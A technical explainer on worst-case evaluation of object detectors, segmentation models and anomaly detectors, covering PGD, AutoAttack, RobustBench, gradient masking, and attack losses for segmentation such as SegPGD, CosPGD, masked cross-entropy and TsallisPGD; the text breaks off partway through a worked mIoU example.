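# Testing object detectors, segmentation models and anomaly detectors against worst-case inputs

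## What is measured, and how it is done for image classifiers

Perception models are machine-learning systems that describe a scene from camera images or other sensor data. The simplest, the image classifier, gives one label to a whole image. Many practical applications use three other kinds of model. An object detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement, vehicle or person. An anomaly detector outputs a score, for the whole image or for each pixel, that should be higher the less the input resembles the normal examples in its training data.

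Object detectors, segmentation models and anomaly detectors all have uses in which a mistake can hurt someone. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) names autonomous vehicles and perception-based robots, which need to locate people to avoid them. For segmentation, the large benchmark study *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) lists medical image analysis, where a model may trace the edge of a tumour. Anomaly detectors inspect manufactured parts, and if one misses a crack in a brake disc, the disc could be fitted to a car.

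Developers normally test object detectors, segmentation models and anomaly detectors on held-out images from the same source as the training data. A model that scores well on this test can still give a wrong output when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In worst-case evaluation, testers search for such inputs and measure how far performance falls. Most of the methods come from work on classifiers, and some of their assumptions do not hold for models that output boxes, pixel labels or anomaly scores.

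### The in-distribution worst case

Take a test image x with correct label y, and let Δ be the set of changes that the tester allows. The worst case for that image is the lowest performance the model shows on any x + δ with δ in Δ. A classifier's performance on a single image is either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), so the minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every allowed version. The average of these minima over n test images is the robust accuracy:

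robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ ∈ Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here f is the classifier, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The threat model consists of the set Δ and the information about f that the search may use. In a white-box attack, the search uses the tested model's gradients, while in a transfer attack, the tester computes the change on another model and then tries it on the tested one.

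The most common choice of Δ is the ℓ∞ ball:

Δ = { δ : |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j }

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write budgets in steps of 1/255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Every value can change at once, each in its own direction, as long as the result is still a valid image. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same.

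*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and to 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These values come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label stays the same for every in-distribution input in the ball, and a changed answer is therefore the model's error. The paper acknowledges that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

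The worst case is "in-distribution" in the sense that the starting images come from the training source and the changes are too small to make them a new kind of picture. Performance under distribution shift, such as fog when the training images were sunny or a new camera with a different sensor, is a different quantity. Croce and colleagues score it as an average over types and severities of corruption, because no adversary chooses the corruption. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* instead takes the lowest score over a fixed list of at most a couple of dozen corruptions, whereas the worst case under attack is a minimum over a continuous ball of possible changes. Across its 76 segmentation models, reliability under attack correlated only weakly with performance under corruption, and only for ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, nearly all the models failed completely, so their scores varied too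 little to show much correlation. Good performance under corruption is therefore poor evidence of good worst-case performance on in-distribution images.

### Projected gradient descent

Testers cannot check every image in the ball. An ImageNet picture at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and at 4/255 most of them can take nine levels. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore search the ball for images that the classifier gets wrong. The basic search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the reference attack.

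PGD needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which tells it whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed one. The last operation is the projection, Π, and the whole step reads:

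xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Suppose the budget ε is 8 colour levels and the step size α is 2. A colour value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down. After the last step, the tester checks the predicted label and often runs the attack again from other random starting points. The attack increases the loss; "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

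Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this search was reliable. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, which they had trained on PGD's output. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that an improved PGD on the same cross-entropy loss lowered that model's accuracy from the originally reported 47.04% to 44.75%, while the drops for other models were much larger.

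### Upper bounds, lower bounds and masked gradients

A successful attack produces an image on which the model is wrong, which proves that the model is not robust for that input. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the ball may contain no such image or the search may have missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. A certificate is a proof that no change in the ball alters the label. If the reasoning is too coarse to complete the proof, the image does not count even when the model is robust for it, so certified accuracy is a lower bound.

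When a model has both an upper bound from attacks and a certified lower bound, its true robust accuracy lies between them. Croce and Hein attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained with certification in mind. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, and the verified lower bound was 93.32%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points. Gaps this small are unusual. Certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models not trained to be certifiable, which is why Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds.

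The upper bound also has a weakness, called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies the term to defences that lack useful gradients for building adversarial examples. An attack that follows such gradients moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so the model looks robust when it isn't. The bound remains valid but can be very loose, and the number alone doesn't reveal this. Masking cannot inflate a certificate, because a certificate rests on a proof rather than a search.

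Some defences mask gradients through operations that have no usable derivative, others through randomness, and others through computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Numerical rounding can also mask gradients. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand leaves every decision the same, but the probability of the winning class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant made PGD far more effective. Without that correction, an attack on cross-entropy left the model at 79.67% accuracy, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. In the most extreme case they tested, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack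 and 0.00% under the full set.

This problem still occurs, even though it was identified earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss around test images for a recent defence and found a surface full of spikes and local minima, on which naive gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Switching off the model's internal randomness smoothed the surface but left a significant local minimum. Two checks available at the time would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was untrustworthy.

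### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, other researchers' attacks had broken so many published defences that a claimed robust accuracy meant little without an independent test. Croce and Hein wanted a test with no settings for the defender to get wrong. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and replaced both.

Their Auto-PGD begins with a large step, 2ε, and reviews its progress at preset checkpoints. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size, and it then resumes from the best point so far. The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

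DLR = −( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator alike, so the trick with the factor of a thousand no longer works. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a targeted form of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps the ones that help. It uses no gradients, so it is a safeguard against gradient masking. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent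 conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8.

No attack in the ensemble was reliable on its own. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gaps for Square Attack and FAB were 70 and 59 points, and even the most consistent attack, Auto-PGD with the new loss, had a gap of almost 12 points on one model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the four attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The 79.28% was FAB's and equalled the model's accuracy on clean images, so FAB had caused no new errors. The full ensemble reduced accuracy to 18.50%, lower than any single attack did.

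It can go below its best member because AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it. Suppose that, of ten images, one attack breaks numbers 1 to 4 and another breaks numbers 3 to 6. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, and together they leave 40%. In symbols, with cᵢₐ equal to 1 if the model withstands attack a on image i and 0 if it does not:

ensemble accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ

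The worst case over several attacks is each image's lowest score across the attacks, averaged over all images. This saves time, since each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. The method works because a classifier's answer to an image is either right or wrong, so further attacks cannot make a wrong answer worse, and because the result on one image does not affect the result on another.

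Croce and colleagues built RobustBench on this procedure. It combines a public leaderboard, with fixed datasets and perturbation budgets, and a library of the ranked models. They excluded models with zero gradients, randomness in the forward pass or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard attack handles these reliably. They also invited adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for a particular defence, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to the accuracy under AutoAttack. In doing so, they acknowledged that a fixed test can only be a minimum standard and that defences may come to fit it.

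AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the reference for classifiers in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on four of RobustBench's tracks. The best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary model. Criticism now focuses on the design of the test. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that it scores models at a single ε and does not show how far the result lies from the true worst case. The first objection is more serious, since all ten models in their ImageNet comparison moved by at least two places in the ranking when they varied ε. Their data give less support to the second. On the 13 models held back for testing, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under ℓ∞ on an index of attack strength, where 100% is the best result of all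 their attacks combined, although that best result is itself only an upper bound on robustness.

### Scores for regions, boxes and anomalies

Accuracy per image makes no sense for a model that outputs a map or a set of boxes, so the three tasks have their own scores. The scores for two of the tasks are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where a predicted region and a true region overlap, divided by the area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43.

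In segmentation, testers compute intersection over union (IoU) for each class and average over the classes. The IoU of a class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of the class's pixels it misses. Testers usually add up these counts over the whole test set before dividing, so each image's effect on the score depends on the other images.

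A detector's predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box not already matched to another prediction exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The tester sorts the boxes by confidence, then goes down the list computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over recall levels for one class. If there are two real cars and the model predicts three boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when the model has found the first car and 2/3 when it has found the second, so AP is about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. If a second class had an AP of 0.50, mAP would be about 0.67.

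The standard measure for anomaly detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on where the user sets the alarm threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound parts score 0.6 and 0.2, the defective part scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

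### What breaks outside classification

In segmentation, the attack has to change many pixel labels with one perturbation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) put the number at 100,000 or more per image in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. A loss that works well for attacking one label can keep optimizing pixels that are already misclassified. An attack can also succeed on only part of an image. If one attack ruins the left half of a map and another the right half, the tester cannot combine the two results, because each comes from a different perturbed image. The usual score pools pixel counts over the test set, so the perturbed version of an image with the lowest IoU may not be the one that lowers the final score most.

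Failure is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier. Winter and colleagues note that an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, whereas a detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, put the box in the wrong place or report an object that does not exist. An attack that is strong in one of these respects can be weak in another, so testers must decide which errors matter before they can say which result is the most damaging.

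An attack on an anomaly detector has to change the score in a different direction depending on the input. Lowering the score of a defective part can let the defect pass, while raising the score of a sound part can stop the production line unnecessarily. Without a threshold, no single score is right or wrong. AUROC compares pairs of inputs, so the damage from attacking one image depends on what happens to the scores of all the others.

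## Attack objectives for segmentation models

To run PGD on a segmentation model, a tester needs one number that measures how wrong the whole label map is. Early attacks maximised the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all pixels, an obvious choice because developers already minimise it in training, but these attacks did badly. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) says they led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

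Attacks of this kind need many steps before their results mean much. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. They trained the network on images altered by PGD, then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Its mean IoU over the classes (mIoU) was 28.79% after 10 steps, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would have given a valid upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, but one more than seven times as high as the 100-step result.

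### Why summed cross-entropy makes a weak attack

Let p be the probability the model assigns to a pixel's true class. The pixel's loss, −log p, keeps growing as p approaches 0, long after the model starts mislabeling the pixel. PGD's behavior depends on how the gradient varies with p.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. The squared length of the gradient is therefore (1 − p)² plus the squared probabilities of the K − 1 wrong classes. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares have the smallest total when the wrong classes share 1 − p equally, and the total can never exceed 1 − p. In their segmentation study, Croce and colleagues derive these bounds from the argument:

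K/(K−1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both bounds rise as p falls, so the pixels that the model gets most badly wrong have the largest gradients. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, K is 21. The bounds then put the gradient's length between 0.10 and 0.33 for a pixel that the model labels correctly with p = 0.9, and between 1.01 and 1.40 for one that it labels wrongly with p = 0.01.

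PGD adds up the gradient contributions of all pixels and keeps only the sign of the total. Suppose that raising a colour value would increase the loss of the correctly classified pixel and reduce the loss of the misclassified one, and that the logits of both pixels react equally strongly. The correctly classified pixel then contributes 0.1 and the misclassified one −0.99. The total is −0.89, so PGD lowers the colour value. This increases the loss of the misclassified pixel, which has no effect on the score, and makes the correctly classified pixel harder to misclassify.

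When Gu and colleagues attacked a robustly trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC, misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss throughout the run. A rising loss is therefore poor evidence that an attack on a segmentation model is making progress, so they tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead.

### Weighting right and wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into a part for the pixels that are still right and a part for those that are already wrong. With N pixels, the loss at step t of T is

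L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ CE(right pixels) + λ/N · Σ CE(wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

where CE is the cross-entropy. At the first step λ is 0, so only the right pixels count. It then climbs to just under ½, where both kinds of pixel have nearly the same weight.

SegPGD increases λ, the weight on already misclassified pixels, during the attack because later steps may flip those pixels back if the loss ignores them. Gu and colleagues report that λ = 0 throughout did not work well for this reason, and that other constant values below ½ did not reliably help. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one. Gu and colleagues also compared SegPGD with PGD on eight models, covering two architectures and two datasets, each with standard and with adversarial training. SegPGD produced lower mIoU for the same number of steps.

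Its schedule loses part of the advantage early. In a run of 100 steps, the correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 has a weighted factor of (1 − λ) · 0.1, and the misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has a factor of λ · 0.99. The misclassified pixel's factor becomes larger at step 20 (0.094 versus 0.091) and stays larger for the rest of the run. The split is also coarse, since a pixel that is barely correct gets the same weight as one classified correctly with high confidence, and a pixel's weight jumps when it switches between correct and incorrect classification.

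*CosPGD* (2023) presents an attack for pixel-wise prediction tasks in general, with a weight that changes smoothly. In the form that Croce and colleagues give, each pixel's cross-entropy is multiplied by

w = σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖₂

Here u is the vector of the pixel's logits, u_y is the logit of the true class, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1. The ratio is the cosine similarity between the model's output and the ideal output, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. If a model with three classes outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after σ, the weight is about 0.99 when the first class is the true one and about 0.11 when the second is. Pixels that the model confidently misclassifies therefore contribute little to the sum, without a schedule to reduce their weight.

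### Jensen-Shannon and masked losses

Croce and colleagues kept the aim and changed the loss itself. Their first choice was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They apply it to the model's prediction and the correct answer, which puts all its probability on one class. The divergence then depends only on p:

L_JS = log 2 + ½ · [ p · log p − (1 + p) · log(1 + p) ]

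The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a pixel's one-hot label and its predicted distribution is 0 when p, the probability of the correct class, is 1, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times ½ · p · log((1 + p)/p), a factor that goes to 0 as p does. The factor is 0.336 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.023 for a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01. Multiplying by 1 − p, the size of the cross-entropy gradient at the correct class's logit, gives 0.034 and 0.023. The correctly classified pixel therefore counts about one and a half times as much as the misclassified one, compared with about a tenth as much under cross-entropy.

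A model learns little from a loss that is flat at its worst mistakes, so this property would be bad for training. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

The second loss, masked cross-entropy, drops the wrong pixels altogether:

L_MCE = 1[the model labels the pixel correctly] · CE

The masked loss, which leaves out pixels that are already misclassified, is the SegPGD loss with λ held at 0, a setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that pixels may flip back to the correct class and make the attack oscillate. They optimised the loss with Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size according to whether the loss rises. Because a masked loss can fall just because another pixel has been fooled, they apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

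Run this way, the masked loss was the strongest single attack on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, in 11 of 18 combinations of model and budget. The comparison included SegPGD, CosPGD and all three new losses. Its lead was widest at large budgets. On a robustly trained UPerNet model for Pascal VOC, it reduced pixel accuracy to 31.5% at 12/255, compared with 38.6% for the Jensen-Shannon loss. At 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 89.2% for the masked loss.

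Croce and colleagues conjecture that whether an attack should mask out pixels that are already misclassified depends on how much it can change each pixel. With a large perturbation budget, misclassified pixels end up far from the decision boundary and seldom become correct again, so the attack can ignore them. With a small budget, most pixels are still correct or only just misclassified, so the attack has to take all of them into account. This would also explain why masking can fail in one study and succeed in another, though the two studies also used different optimisers.

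### An objective for mean IoU

Pixel accuracy gives more weight to classes that cover more pixels. An attack that turns a large road into pavement lowers pixel accuracy more than one that erases a distant pedestrian, but mIoU weights both classes equally. Testers compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over the test set, so an attack cannot lower it directly one image at a time. Croce and colleagues get around this by using an upper bound on mIoU that can be split into per-image terms.

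For class s, with TP, FP and FN pooled in this way, let N_s = TP_s + FN_s be the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. Leaving FP out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / N_s

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over the K classes and writing TP_s as a sum over images i gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) · Σ_s TP_s / N_s = (1/K) · Σ_i Σ_s TP_{s,i} / N_s

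Every correct pixel of class s adds 1/(K · N_s) to the class-balanced accuracy, where K is the number of classes and N_s is the number of pixels of class s in the dataset. It adds this amount whatever the model predicts on other images, so the attack can treat each image separately. If a dataset has a million road pixels and ten thousand pixels of people, each person pixel counts a hundred times as much as a road pixel.

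A model's mIoU is never higher than its class-balanced accuracy, but it can be lower. If a class has 100 pixels and the model labels 60 of them correctly, the class's accuracy is 0.60. If the model also gives that label to 50 pixels of other classes, the class's IoU is only 60/150, or 0.40. The inequality holds for any set of perturbed images, so an attack that reduces class-balanced accuracy to 5% also reduces mIoU to 5% or less.

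The third loss puts these weights into the masked cross-entropy:

L_MCE-Bal = (1/N_y) · 1[the model labels the pixel correctly] · CE

where N_y is the size of the pixel's true class. Croce and colleagues count the class sizes on the training set so that the attack uses no information from the test set. This loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 cases. On the robust UPerNet model at 12/255 it left an mIoU of 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unweighted mask, but pixel accuracy was higher, at 36.9% instead of 31.5%. The better objective depends on the score that the tester intends to report. It also depends on the budget, because at 4/255 the balanced loss was the weakest of the five on this model by either score.

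Testers also have to decide whether background pixels count. Many leave them out when they train or score a model. Croce and colleagues treat them as a separate class, arguing that an attacker could not realistically confine a perturbation to the other pixels.

### Starting from a larger budget

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. The gradients seemed sound, since large enough perturbation budgets brought accuracy down to zero. They concluded that the search needed a larger budget at the start, and borrowed a schedule from earlier attacks on classifiers under a different norm.

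The schedule divides 300 steps into three stages. For a final budget ε, the first 90 steps search a ball of radius 2ε around the original image, the next 90 a ball of radius 1.5ε, and the last 120 a ball of radius ε. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its current image onto the smaller ball and continues from there. With ε = 8/255, a colour value may change by up to 16 levels in the first stage, 12 in the second and 8 in the third. The final image is always within the final budget ε, so the result is still a valid upper bound on the model's robustness.

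Croce and colleagues compared the shrinking radius with two other ways of using 300 steps, a single run at constant ε and three 100-step runs from different random starts. The shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, by the widest margin at 12/255.

### Separating the loss from the optimiser

The robust UPerNet model at 12/255 is a useful test case because its measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Croce and colleagues measured a pixel accuracy of 56.6% under CosPGD, 45.3% under SegPGD and 31.5% under masked cross-entropy. A tester who used only CosPGD would have overestimated the model's accuracy by 25 points.

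Those figures do not isolate the effect of the losses, however. Croce and colleagues found no published code for SegPGD or CosPGD, so they reimplemented both and ran them on plain PGD with a fixed step size. They ran their own losses on Auto-PGD with the shrinking radius. Matyasko and colleagues later tested every loss with the same Auto-PGD, radius schedule and 300 steps. The table compares the two groups' results on this model, in per cent. A dash means that the group did not report the loss in its comparison.

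| Attack loss | Pixel accuracy, different optimisers | mIoU, different optimisers | Pixel accuracy, shared optimiser | mIoU, shared optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | – | – | 53.1 | 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 26.4 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 15.8 | 35.9 | 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 15.1 | 38.4 | 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 10.3 | 31.5 | 10.1 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9 | 6.7 | – | – |

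The Jensen-Shannon and masked losses, which had the better optimiser in both comparisons, barely changed, while CosPGD improved by 22 points and overtook Jensen-Shannon. The optimiser probably explains most of CosPGD's gain, though differences between the two implementations may explain some of it. Under equal conditions, the masked loss beats CosPGD by about 3 points instead of 25. The choice of loss still matters a good deal, because summed cross-entropy trails the masked loss by more than 21 points even with the better optimiser.

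These attacks all fix the perturbation budget and maximize the damage. ALMA prox instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes 99% of an image's pixels to be misclassified. Croce and colleagues compared it with the masked loss by ALMA prox's criterion, on 160 images from Pascal VOC. The two were about equally strong on an ordinary model. On a robust model, with perturbations limited to 32/255, the masked loss reached the 99% mark on every image, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of them despite using more steps.

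### TsallisPGD

The results so far leave testers with several losses, each strongest at a different budget. TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces them with a single family of losses and a parameter q that sets which pixels matter most. Its loss for one pixel is the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 0 it is simply 1 − p. For any q below 1 the loss has a ceiling of 1/(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), and the derivative of −log p is −1/p, so

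∂L_q/∂p = p^(1−q) · ∂L_CE/∂p

The Tsallis gradient is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). For q below 1, this weight is close to 0 when p is close to 0. With q = −1, the weight is p², so the gradient's magnitude is 0.81 · 0.1 = 0.081 for the pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.0001 · 0.99, or about 0.0001, for the pixel with p = 0.01. In the earlier example, where the two pixels pulled a colour value in opposite directions, the pixel with p = 0.9 now determines the sign of the combined gradient.

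The weight grows with p while 1 − p shrinks, so their product has a peak in between. To find it, Matyasko and colleagues multiply the lower bound on the squared cross-entropy gradient by the squared weight. The part that depends on p is p^(2(1−q)) · (1 − p)². Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − q)/p = 1/(1 − p), and therefore

p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The peak lies at p = 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.67 for q = −1 and at 0.5 for q = 0, and it moves to 0 as q approaches 1. These are peaks of a lower bound on the gradient's length. They are only a proxy for the peak of the length itself, which also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes.

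Matyasko and colleagues first tried six fixed values of q on one robust model for each of three datasets. On the UPerNet model for Pascal VOC, the value that left the lowest pixel accuracy was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. The same values were best at the same budgets on ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes and a background class. On both datasets, attacks aimed at more confident pixels worked better at larger budgets, which fits the conjecture that flipped pixels seldom revert to the correct class when the budget is large. On Cityscapes, however, −2 was best at the smallest budget and −1 at the two larger ones, and different values gave the lowest mIoU. Combining the results of several fixed values worked better than any one value alone in all nine settings, which suggests that different values of q flip different pixels.

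They therefore let q change during the attack. They tested six linear schedules on held-out validation images and chose the one that goes from −2 to 1. With this schedule, the attack begins by concentrating on pixels with p around 0.75 and ends as ordinary cross-entropy, much as SegPGD ends with nearly equal weights. They used this schedule for every model and budget in the final test.

The next table gives their pixel accuracies, in per cent, for the three robust models on which they had tried the fixed values. The "best other loss" is the strongest of SegPGD, CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy in each row. Segmenter is based on a vision transformer.

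| Dataset and model | Budget | Summed cross-entropy | Best other loss | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 0.25/255 | 72.0 | 63.7 (masked) | 62.9 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 0.5/255 | 42.2 | 26.2 (masked) | 27.3 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 1/255 | 16.2 | 2.7 (masked) | 4.1 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 (SegPGD, Jensen-Shannon) | 88.7 |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | 8/255 | 77.2 | 73.0 (SegPGD) | 72.8 |
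| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | 12/255 | 53.1 | 31.5 (masked) | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | 4/255 | 57.0 | 55.5 (SegPGD) | 55.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | 8/255 | 39.8 | 34.0 (CosPGD) | 34.0 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | 12/255 | 19.8 | 9.6 (CosPGD) | 9.1 |

Across all seven models and 21 settings, TsallisPGD produced the lowest pixel accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13. The 16 were all six settings on ADE20K, seven of nine on Pascal VOC and three of six on Cityscapes. On the Cityscapes model at 1/255, three of the older losses beat it.

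TsallisPGD's practical advantage is consistency. The strongest alternative changes from row to row, and a tester who uses TsallisPGD does not have to guess which it will be. The margins over that alternative are small, though. When Croce and colleagues repeated their attacks on the UPerNet model with three random seeds, the pixel accuracy under a single loss had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. The 0.2-point lead at 8/255 could therefore be chance, but the 0.8-point lead at 12/255 probably is not.

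Matyasko and colleagues also left out the balanced masked loss, which was designed for mIoU. At 12/255 on the UPerNet model, TsallisPGD reduced mIoU to 9.7%, while Croce and colleagues had reduced it to 6.7% using the balanced loss with the same optimiser and number of steps. Across the nine settings on robust Pascal VOC and ADE20K models that both groups tested, the balanced loss produced the lower mIoU in seven. For a tester who reports mIoU, the balanced loss is still the better single attack on these models.

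*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) introduces EroSeg, an attack designed mainly to produce training images. EroSeg first attacks correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. It then raises this threshold by the formula τ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t), which gives 0.91 at the first step and more than 0.99 by the fifth. The idea is that segmentation models use neighbouring pixels to correct each other, so errors should spread from weak regions, such as object edges, into stable ones. Foreground pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. On Pascal VOC at 8/255, EroSeg brought mIoU below 3% within 10 steps and beat PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and one other attack. The paper does not compare it with the Jensen-Shannon or masked losses, so its rank among the strongest attacks is unknown.

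## Scoring segmentation models under attack

No attack loss is the strongest against every segmentation model, so testers run several attacks and keep the most damaging results. For pixel accuracy, they can do this image by image, as with a classifier. Pixel accuracy is the number of correct pixels divided by the total number of pixels, and attacks can't change the total. Choosing the perturbed version with the fewest correct pixels for each image therefore always gives the lowest score.

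The same method can fail for mean IoU, because testers usually pool each class's overlap and union over the whole test set. An attack can shrink the overlap by removing the class's label from pixels that should have it, and enlarge the union by adding the label to pixels that should not have it. How much either change lowers the score depends on the totals from all the other images.

### Why the worst mIoU is not a per-image minimum

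Suppose a test set has two images and one class, "person", and the tester has run two attacks, A and B. The table gives the pixel counts.

| Image | Attack | Overlap | Union | IoU of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 1 | B | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A | 200 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 400 | 0.05 |

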